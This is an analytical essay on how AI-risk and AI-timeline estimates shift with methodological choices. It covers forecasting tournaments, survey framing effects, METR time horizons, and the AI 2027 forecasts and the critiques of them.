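| Ratio | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.02 | 1.07 | 2.62 |

The two groups disagree most about 2030 if we compare ratios, and most about 2100 if we subtract.

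The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading threat. Half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on short-range forecasts.

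### The spread behind the medians

In 2026 the blogger titotal re-examined the tournament's raw data and found that the highest superforecaster estimate of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Some superforecasters answered exactly zero, which a logarithmic graph cannot show, so titotal plotted those answers at one in a quadrillion. The highest answer is at least 3.8 trillion times that value, and the ratio is infinite if the zeros are taken literally. titotal included the zeros in the medians and quartiles but not in the standard deviations, which therefore probably understate the spread.

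For 2100, all but two of the 29 AI experts gave answers between roughly one in a thousand and near certainty. The 15 specialists in existential risk agreed most closely, to within one or two orders of magnitude. Both groups disagreed much more about 2030, and the AI experts' answers for that year spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The middle half of the superforecasters' answers also covered a wider range for 2030 than for 2100, and a wider range for AI than for nuclear war or natural disasters.

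titotal wasn't sure why the nearer date produced more disagreement. Part of the reason may be arithmetic. No probability can exceed 100%, so a group with a median of 3% has room for only a factor of 33 above it, while a group with a median of one in a million has room for a factor of a million.

Much of the range also makes no practical difference. If the most sceptical superforecaster had said one in a million instead, the median would still be 0.38% and the arithmetic mean would barely change.

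### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. Their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger's first thought was that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

The researchers then went back to members of the same sample and showed them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). This time people had to fill in the X in "1 in X".

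| Extinction by 2100 | In percentages | As "1 in X", with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance to about 270. A government might reasonably spend heavily to reduce the first risk and nothing to reduce the second.

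The experiment can't show how much of this came from the format, because respondents saw the format and the examples together. Percentages may pull people towards whole numbers between 1 and 99, and a list of very rare events may pull them towards tiny probabilities. The respondents had also answered before, so some may have taken the second request as a hint that their first answers were too high. A reader of the results proposed a better design, in which one group sees the rare events written as percentages and another fills in "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five.

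When the institute tried removing the rarest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger could not tell whether they were badly calibrated or only wanted to say that the risk was very small. If they only meant that it was very small, their number depends on where the researchers ended the list. High numbers can be just as hard to interpret. By Karger's account, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, told an interviewer that she was an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction and put the chance at about 15%.

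Examples of rare events can also raise an estimate and make it more accurate. Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million, heard the figure for lightning, and changed the guess to one in 70,000. The answer is around one in 50,000. Researchers can use questions with known answers to find out which way of asking works best, but they would still have to assume that it also works best for extinction, where nobody can check the answer.

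When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not yet repeated the experiment with superforecasters or AI experts. One of its employees expected a weaker effect in these groups, since experts mostly had settled views and superforecasters were used to thinking in probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect thousands of times weaker could still matter. If the new format lowered the AI experts' answers only a hundredfold, their 3% would become 0.03%. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys experts several times a year. In late 2025 a LEAP author wrote that it was testing framing effects and would publish more about them. The comment was a reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025).

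Other surveys of Americans vary less, but still a lot. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes earlier work in which the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports a US median of 5% for extinction from any cause this century, the same as the college graduates' figure. So the median for AI alone in one sample was three times the median for all causes combined in two others.

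### Surveys of AI researchers

The most widely quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, was its third, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

In 2022 AI Impacts asked researchers to divide 100% among possible outcomes of advanced AI, and the median for "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5%. This format makes small probabilities awkward to report. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million has to enter 0.0001% and make the other answers add up to 99.9999%, and may well round to 0% or 1% instead.

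The same survey had two more direct questions. The median answer was 5% for AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and 10% for the same outcome resulting from a failure to control AI. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome, so no one could consistently give it the higher probability. But different people received the two questions, and AI Impacts pointed out that the median was close to the divide between answers of 5% and 10%. Few people give a number in between, so a handful of respondents can double the median.

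In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the general question. Their median was again 5%, but their mean was 16.2%. Both accurately summarize answers that ranged from 0% to 100%, but the median describes a typical researcher, while the mean depends heavily on the most worried ones. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, their median is 5% and their mean is 17.6%. If the last person switches to 90%, the mean rises to 23.6% and the median stays at 5%.

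Wording also affects the timelines. The earliest of these surveys, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), asked some questions in two forms. One gave a probability, such as 50%, and asked for the year by which an event would be that likely. The other gave a number of years and asked for the probability. Someone with a definite forecast should give consistent answers either way, but the form of the question affected the answers for every event in the survey. The researchers averaged the two, which is a reasonable compromise, but the published date then depends on how much weight each form gets.

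A later survey asked when AI could do all tasks and when it could do all occupations, and the median dates were 69 years apart. An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The LEAP author replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two are equivalent. Perhaps some respondents pictured a list of separate tasks when asked about tasks, but a surgeon or judge whom patients or the public would have to accept when asked about occupations. Even so, 69 years is a large gap, longer than the time from the start of AI research at Dartmouth to the release of ChatGPT.

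LEAP's question about progress by 2030 had a different problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each as the best match. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A predicted share of the panel is not the probability of a scenario, since a forecaster who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario would give the same answer as one who thinks that share is only slightly more likely than not. The institute corrected its report after titotal and another critic objected.

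### What counts as a catastrophe

Disempowerment, unlike extinction, can leave everyone alive. Most people could also survive a "catastrophe", which the Forecasting Research Institute defines as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The experts' estimate was six times as high as the superforecasters' for extinction but only about twice as high for catastrophe.

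The newest figures are from a LEAP survey conducted in May and June 2026 and published in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They also depend on how fast respondents assumed AI would progress up to 2030. The table shows them beside the earlier medians.

| Who answered | What AI causes | By | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
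| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming slow progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, assuming rapid progress | Over 10% of people die within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |

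Any of these figures could appear in a headline as the chance of an AI disaster. The 10% figure from 2026 covers a much milder outcome than the 3% figure from 2022 and assumes rapid progress, so the two don't show that experts became three times as worried.

A small follow-up to the tournament shows how much the apparent disagreement can depend on the outcome and date in the question. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute recruited eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group gave 25% and the sceptics 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and their estimates barely converged. But when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, including collapses in population and wellbeing short of extinction,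 the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

Karger took this to mean that the groups disagreed mainly about timing. That may be right, but the set of outcomes changed along with the date, so some of the sceptics' 300-fold increase could come from including milder outcomes. Asking about extinction alone over 1,000 years would have separated the two effects.

Small additions to a question can matter too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, who gave Carlsmith's argument its highest total. The survey used the AI Impacts question but told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median was 50% before and 70% after, compared with 5% for AI researchers. Most of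 the gap with researchers probably reflects who attends a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but the added instruction also rules out regulation, one of the main reasons for optimism.

The audience also chose from seven ranges instead of writing a number. The lowest was "under 5%", which the researchers counted as 2.5%, so someone who thought the risk was one in a million counted the same in the average as someone who thought it was 2.5%. The ranges also exaggerated the talk's effect on the median, which could only move from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. It jumped twenty points, while the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

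### Asking language models

In November 2026 the psychologist Julian Kauk put the AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the median answer was 10% and that nine-tenths of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The same share of the human researchers gave answers between 0% and 70%, and the standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large.

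This agreement is partly due to averaging, since Kauk averaged five answers from each model while each researcher answered once, but that isn't the main reason. Going by Kauk's reliability figures, single answers would have a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points instead of 4.6, still far below the researchers' 23.

The larger problem is that the models' estimates are not independent. Developers trained the models on much of the same text, which probably included published expert surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers also train models to answer sensitive questions in similar ways. Kauk makes both points and regards the 10% as a record of current models' answers rather than an independent judgment.

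A standard formula shows how much such overlap can cost. If the errors in any two answers have correlation ρ, the average of *n* answers is as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 241 models are worth about ten independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth two. The narrow spread can't tell us which is closer, because an error that all the models share shifts every answer by the same amount and leaves them just as close together.

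Kauk's statistical model predicts an estimate of 7% from a typical AI model that costs $0.03 per million input tokens (fragments of words), and 13.2% from one that costs $16. More expensive models tend to be more capable, and that capability may lead to higher estimates. They may also have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' but not higher, and letting a model reason for longer hardly changed its estimate.

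Kauk also used only one prompt, asking for a probability between 0 and 1 and then describing four ways AI could cause a disaster, with examples such as engineered pathogens and systems that deceive their operators. The human researchers answered the question without that list. Kauk suggests varying the wording, language and context in future studies. The "1 in X" format would be an obvious variation to try. All 3,330 queries in the original study cost about $35, so this would be much cheaper than asking the experts again.

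## AI 2027 and METR's time horizons

Davidson and Cotra had no direct measure of how close AI was to doing a person's job. Since March 2025, forecasters have been able to extrapolate a measure from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times people on software tasks and works out the task length at which an AI system fails half the time. This length, called the time horizon, has doubled every few months. The AI 2027 scenario used that trend to argue that AI could outdo the best human programmers by 2027.

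### What a time horizon is

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines an AI system's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. The time the system takes is not counted. GPT-4, from 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes.

By 2026 METR had 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Typically about four software engineers attempted each one, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it had no valid times and used an expert's figure instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Each AI system then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

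chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>).

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon in March 2026, has an *h* of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. The formula gives it a 40% chance on a 24-hour task and an 80% chance on a 1.2-hour task. People quote both the 12-hour and the 1.2-hour figures, which are points on the same curve.

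### METR tests its own choices

In March 2026, Alexander Barry, writing for METR, recalculated the horizons with other defensible methods, which amounts to a small multiverse analysis. METR had just corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to a quarter, and Barry wanted to know what else might change the estimates.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
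|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Pretend it never fails a task under 15 minutes | 9 h |
| Use the same β for every AI system | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out the public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out the public tasks and correct for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, a better record on short tasks lowers the horizon, which is counterintuitive but follows from the shape of the logistic curve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, but Opus 4.6 occasionally fails them. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks and the 80% point to shorter ones. Across all the reasonable curves Barry tried, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. The version with a single β for every system best predicted results on unseen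 tasks.

METR has published 34 of the tasks, so a developer could have trained on them, though Anthropic said it had not. Opus 4.6's time horizon drops when these tasks are excluded, mostly because of a handful of machine learning research problems, including one that Opus 4.5 never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Opus 4.6 is also good at that kind of problem elsewhere, so its scores may well be genuine, but a few tasks still account for almost five hours of its horizon.

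The task lengths are also rough estimates. Barry estimated that four-fifths of the expert guesses fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks listed as longest are likely to include some whose lengths were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the systems that can do them. He corrected for this by extrapolating from data with extra noise to data with none, but had little confidence in the exact result.

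Nearly all of these changes lower the 50% horizon, so METR's standard figure was close to the top of the range, though nothing suggests that METR chose the method for that reason. Barry considered the choice of tasks more important than the choice of statistical model. METR's confidence interval already reflects the choice of tasks, because METR recalculates the horizon on random resamples of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written after Cotra joined METR, reports a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. But resampling only changes how many tasks of each kind are counted, so it can't show how the system would do on kinds of work that METR never included.

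Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians, questioned the time-horizon scale. They let the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it barely rises between two and thirty minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially. But if some doublings are much easier than others, a steady rate of doubling in the past is weaker evidence about how quickly the next doublings will come.

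METR stopped updating the original graph in May 2026, when its tasks had become too easy to separate the best systems. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) introduced new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, including much longer and more open-ended tasks, and warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than 40 hours.

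Progress was less impressive on work that needs judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't mean that AI can do a week of a researcher's job.

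### From a trend to a date

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which an AI company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. The team also published a model of when a superhuman coder might arrive.

The simpler of AI 2027's two methods extends METR's trend. It starts with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, the level of the best system at the time. The forecasters then estimate the horizon a superhuman coder would need. If that is one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to double about thirteen times, which takes almost five years at the team's median of 4.5 months per doubling.

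The team also considered faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Thirteen doublings then take less than three years. With *T* for the first doubling time and *d* for the ratio between each doubling time and the last, the total for *n* doublings is

*T* × (1 − *d*<sup>*n*</sup>) / (1 − *d*).

When *d* is less than 1, this total stays below *T*/(1 − *d*), however large *n* gets. If *T* is 4.5 months and *d* is 0.9, the limit is 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite by then.

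The table applies this arithmetic starting from April 2025. The team's full model also let AI speed up AI research, which makes the dates earlier, and added time for the coder to become fast and cheap enough.

| 80% horizon needed | Every doubling takes 7 months | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | First takes 7 months, each later one 10% less | First takes 4.5 months, each later one 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
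| One working month | Late 2030 | Late 2028 | Late 2028 | Mid-2027 |
| One working year | Late 2032 | Early 2030 | Mid-2029 | Early 2028 |
| Ten working years | Late 2034 | Mid-2031 | Early 2030 | Mid-2028 |

The team gave 45% of the weight to the faster curve, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower-than-exponential growth. These weights matter because the curves lead to very different dates. If the only possible dates were early 2028 and early 2030, moving the weight on 2028 from 49% to 51% would move the median by two years. The real model included enough other uncertainty that its median would change more gradually.

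Benchmark problems can also differ from real engineering, so the team's second method first estimated when AI would top out on a set of machine learning research problems, then added time for each difference. With Lifland's inputs, the median was December 2028, compared with August 2027 for the method based on time horizons. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that supplied its own inputs, got a median of 2032.

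Recent data suggest that time horizons are much longer on benchmarks than on AI companies' internal research tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal research tasks. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027 were more than 110 times as long as either company's figure.

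Naam discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them are, no system can reach 80% on the whole set. A constant factor of 33 would also be only five doublings, or less than two years at 4.5 months each. A more serious problem for the forecasts is Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or AI 2027 implied.

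### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 titotal, the blogger who later re-examined the 2022 tournament's data, published a critique that called the AI 2027 timeline models "bad". Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding errors. They later conceded several mistakes in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) but defended the main choices.

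titotal's chief complaint was that the faster curve had far too much weight for how little supported it. The team agreed that its original case was underdeveloped, and that one argument for it was wrong, but now thought that 45% had been too low. Its main argument came from METR's own paper. An AI that can do everything an expert can do, however long it takes, has an infinite horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, growth must at some point become faster than exponential.

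This argument is sound, but the trend could still stay exponential until shortly before that AI arrives. The team accepted this possibility but thought it unlikely, because long projects rely on a common set of skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. Going from one minute to two may require a lot of new specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should mostly require slightly better planning. Nobody has data on tasks anywhere near that long, and titotal objected that the curve has horizons growing from 1,000 to 10,000 working years in about five weeks, which is hardly enough time to train a new system.

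The form of the curve also rests on judgment. Lifland later estimated how much easier doublings become at longer horizons, without first working out what his answers implied for *d*. Comparing hours with weeks gave 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months at 0.93 and after 15 months at 0.7. The team settled on a median of 0.92 for its next model, partly because 0.7 fitted the past badly and looked too aggressive compared with other trends. Making the estimates before working out *d* was a good precaution, but the team still checked the result against what it expected.

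titotal also noticed that on the faster curve, the date of an infinite horizon does not depend on the current horizon. It is *T*/(1 − *d*) whether AI can now do tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The team replied that anyone who lowers the current horizon should also lengthen the current doubling time, since doublings get easier as AI gets more capable. That removes the absurdity, but it means that the forecast depends on knowing how far along the curve AI already is.

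Another criticism was that the model fitted the past badly. When run backwards, it implied that AI assistance had once slowed AI research down, which turned out to be the result of a bug. The team assumed that AI was speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and that a superhuman coder would speed it up by a factor of 8.5. Halfway between, the code used the geometric mean of those factors, 3.06. Lifland had meant to use the geometric mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, which gives a factor of 1.87. Fixing the bug delayed the median by nine months. It also made the faster curve fit past horizons well, which the team attributed largely to luck, since nobody had checked the fit before publication.

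titotal drew several other curves through the same data points, each leading to a different future. The team agreed with this entirely and said that the section would have been at home on its own blog. It also agreed, up to a point, that the model understated the uncertainty. To the charge that the model was too complicated for so little data, it replied that leaving a factor out would only mean adjusting for it by intuition afterwards, where readers could not see it.

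For the method based on research problems, the team had guessed the highest achievable score and then adjusted the fitted curve by judgment. In titotal's view, this meant the data had almost no effect on the result. The team defended both steps as reasonable, but admitted that this part of the model was largely rushed, and dropped it from the next version.

The AI 2027 website showed a rising curve next to METR's data, and Alexander and Kokotajlo later cited new AI systems that landed near the curve as modest support for their forecast. titotal pointed out that the curve did not come from the forecast's model. The AI 2027 team apologised, and later discovered that the curve didn't follow its own stated formula either. The team added that the model's typical path was lower than the curve in 2025, so the new systems would have looked like even better evidence for short timelines if the graph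 had shown that path. That would have been evidence of a short doubling time, but hardly any evidence that the doubling time was shrinking.

The underlying disagreement was about whether to publish such models at all. titotal, a physicist, wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a record of successful prediction before anyone based life decisions on it, and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The team answered that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it's far off. Appealing to "extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle what to assume, because it could mean spreading the probability evenly over a thousand years or taking seriously the AI executives who expect AGI within a few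 years.

The reply is right that nobody can avoid forecasting, but it is less clear whether this model improved on its makers' judgment, since that judgment supplied most of the inputs that mattered. Titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, prompted several corrections, and the team added a few of its own. Together, these moved Lifland's median for the horizon method from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. But titotal could find the bug only because the team had published its code, and an intuitive forecast can't be checked that way.

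### How the forecasts changed

The team has since replaced the model and revised its dates several times. Kokotajlo's medians show how much the estimates have moved. An automated coder is an AI that the leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that the company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

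| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

In Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, citing new measurements. He also cut the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes about one and a half doublings, or six months of exponential growth at the new rate.

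By August, the team thought the horizon method had a huge weakness, because nobody knew which horizon, if any, corresponds to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their programmers. In a simplified version of the speed-up method, Kokotajlo assumed that programmers were working twice as fast with AI, that the gain (the speed-up factor minus 1) would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up factor of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028.

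The current speed-up was in dispute. A METR study found a factor between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because programmers who found AI useful were less likely to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic gave a factor of 4. Under Kokotajlo's other assumptions, a factor of 1.04 delays the automated coder until spring 2030, and 4 brings it forward to autumn 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But the same three people set the inputs for every method, and they already had dates in mind. Their overall medians still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa describes a simpler version of the team's model with eight parameters. It predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

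The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues interpreted this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

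Most of their methods gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is again weaker evidence than it looks, because the earliest date comes from keeping only the model runs that match METR's estimate, and several of the other methods also use data from Anthropic. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the figure that changed the forecast most.

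The scenario's predictions have held up fairly well, though AI has mostly advanced more slowly than it described. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) averaged their results by category and found that the quantities they had forecast were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions gave 75%, and their median was 84%. They thought the category average was better and published that figure, the lowest of the three. With more data, they raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%. By November, the speed-up that METR attributed to AI at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario.

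### Which years to count

Anyone extending a trend has to choose where it starts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) found that time horizons had doubled every 135 days in 2025, every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the whole record. At those rates, thirteen doublings would take 4.8, 6.6 and 7.5 years respectively.

When the record is short, moving the start date by a few weeks can change the estimated doubling time. The AI 2027 team compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with GPT-5, which reached 26 minutes in August 2025. Counting from Claude's release in February gave a doubling time of seven months, in line with the old trend. Counting from the publication of the team's forecasting model on 1 April gave four months, in line with the faster trend. The team had miscounted the second interval by a month, and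 the correct figure is 5.3 months, but the same two measurements still support either the slower or the faster trend, depending on the start date.

One way to limit this freedom is to fit each candidate curve to part of the record and see how well it predicts the rest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. The date of the change depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put it in April 2024 for an index that combines many benchmarks, which then rose 90% faster, and in October 2024 for METR's horizons, which then grew 40% faster. Testing curves on unseen data helps to choose among them for forecasts of the next few months, but it's a weak guide to which curve will still hold at the thirteenth doubling.

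### Measurement and extrapolation compared

If the time horizon grows exponentially from 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months, it reaches one working year in early 2030. The table shows how changing each of these choices alone moves that date.

| Choice | Size | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to the 50% horizon | Factor of 1.5 | 2.6 months |
| Including the public tasks or not | Factor of 1.7 | 3.3 months |
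| Curve fitted to the 80% horizon | Factor of 2 | 4.5 months |
| One end of METR's 95% interval or the other | Factor of 12 | 16 months |
| Benchmark tasks or OpenAI's internal tasks | Factor of 33 | 23 months |
| Exponential growth or doublings that each take 10% less time | – | 25 months |
| Horizon of one month or ten years | Factor of 120 | 31 months |
| Doubling time of 4.5 or 7 months | Factor of 1.6 | 32 months |

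An error in the doubling time moves the date more than an error in the starting horizon, because it is repeated in all thirteen doublings. Changing the doubling time by a factor of 1.6 moves the date about ten times as far as a similar change in METR's measurement of the starting horizon. The starting horizon matters even less on the faster curve, where changing it by a factor of 1.5 moves the date by about three weeks.

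This comparison somewhat understates the effect of the measurement choices, because some of them change the trend as well as its starting point. Barry's correction for errors in the task lengths, for example, made little difference to the 50% horizons of systems before Opus 4.5. If a correction lowered the newest system's horizon by 40% and left a system from two years earlier unchanged, a doubling time of 4.5 months over those two years would become 5.2 months, and the forecast would move by about thirteen months instead of three.

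## How far AI risk estimates resemble flexible data analysis

Analysts' discretionary choices change METR's time horizon estimates by a factor of about two, compared with a factor of a thousand or more for some estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe. Alexander Barry found in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that reasonable alternative assumptions mostly kept results within METR's confidence intervals. Estimates of catastrophe lack comparable data for calculating such intervals.

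| Estimate | What it estimates | Main forks | How far the result moved | Alternatives published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas-Groff | Extinction from AGI by 2070 | Reference class, cases counted, type of average | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 | Yes, with a spreadsheet |
| Davidson | AGI by 2036 | First-trial probability, start date, unit of trial | 1% to 18% | Yes, with a tool |
| Cotra | Date of transformative AI | Biological anchor, growth of computation | About fifty years between anchors | Yes |
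| Carlsmith | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Choice of premises, probability of each | 1% to 40% with his own low and high values | Yes, along with reviewers' answers |
| Froolow | Catastrophe from out-of-control AGI | How to combine 42 people's answers | 1.6% to 18.7% | Mostly |
| Survey of college graduates | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Answer format and examples | 1 in 30 million to 2% | Yes |
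| METR | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 | Curve, tasks, errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min to 12 h | Yes, a year after the first paper |
| AI 2027 | Date of a superhuman coder | Shape of the curve, horizon needed, doubling time | Two to three years for each choice | Partly, with public code |

How the question was asked changed the result most, by a factor of 600,000, followed by the choice of reference class and average. For dates, the assumed rate and shape of growth usually mattered more than the starting point. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers differed by a factor of almost four million, but that range reflects disagreement between people. Thorstad and Soares would not have defended each other's numbers, so neither could have chosen freely from the whole range.

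The biggest factors all involve very small probabilities, since a low estimate has far more room to fall than to rise. The amount of data also affects how much an estimate can change. METR has results from hundreds of tasks, which limit how much fitting a different curve can change its estimate. Freitas-Groff has a list of inventions and no extinctions, which constrains the estimate less.

All eight cases come with at least some of the alternatives, which is more than readers got from the psychology papers that Simmons and colleagues criticised. But these are among the best-documented estimates, and a researcher who writes "10%" in a survey usually doesn't publish the reasoning behind it.

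### No null hypothesis

Simmons and colleagues could count false positives because they had generated data with no effect in them. A similar test is possible for AI risk. In a world where no invention could cause extinction, applying Freitas-Groff's formula to its seven threatening inventions would give 6.25%. If each invention instead had a 20% chance of killing everyone, about one in five such worlds would survive all seven (0.8<sup>7</sup> = 21%), and the survivors would also calculate 6.25%. The formula is a reasonable way to express how little seven cases can rule out, but it has no 5% error rate for flexible choices to inflate.

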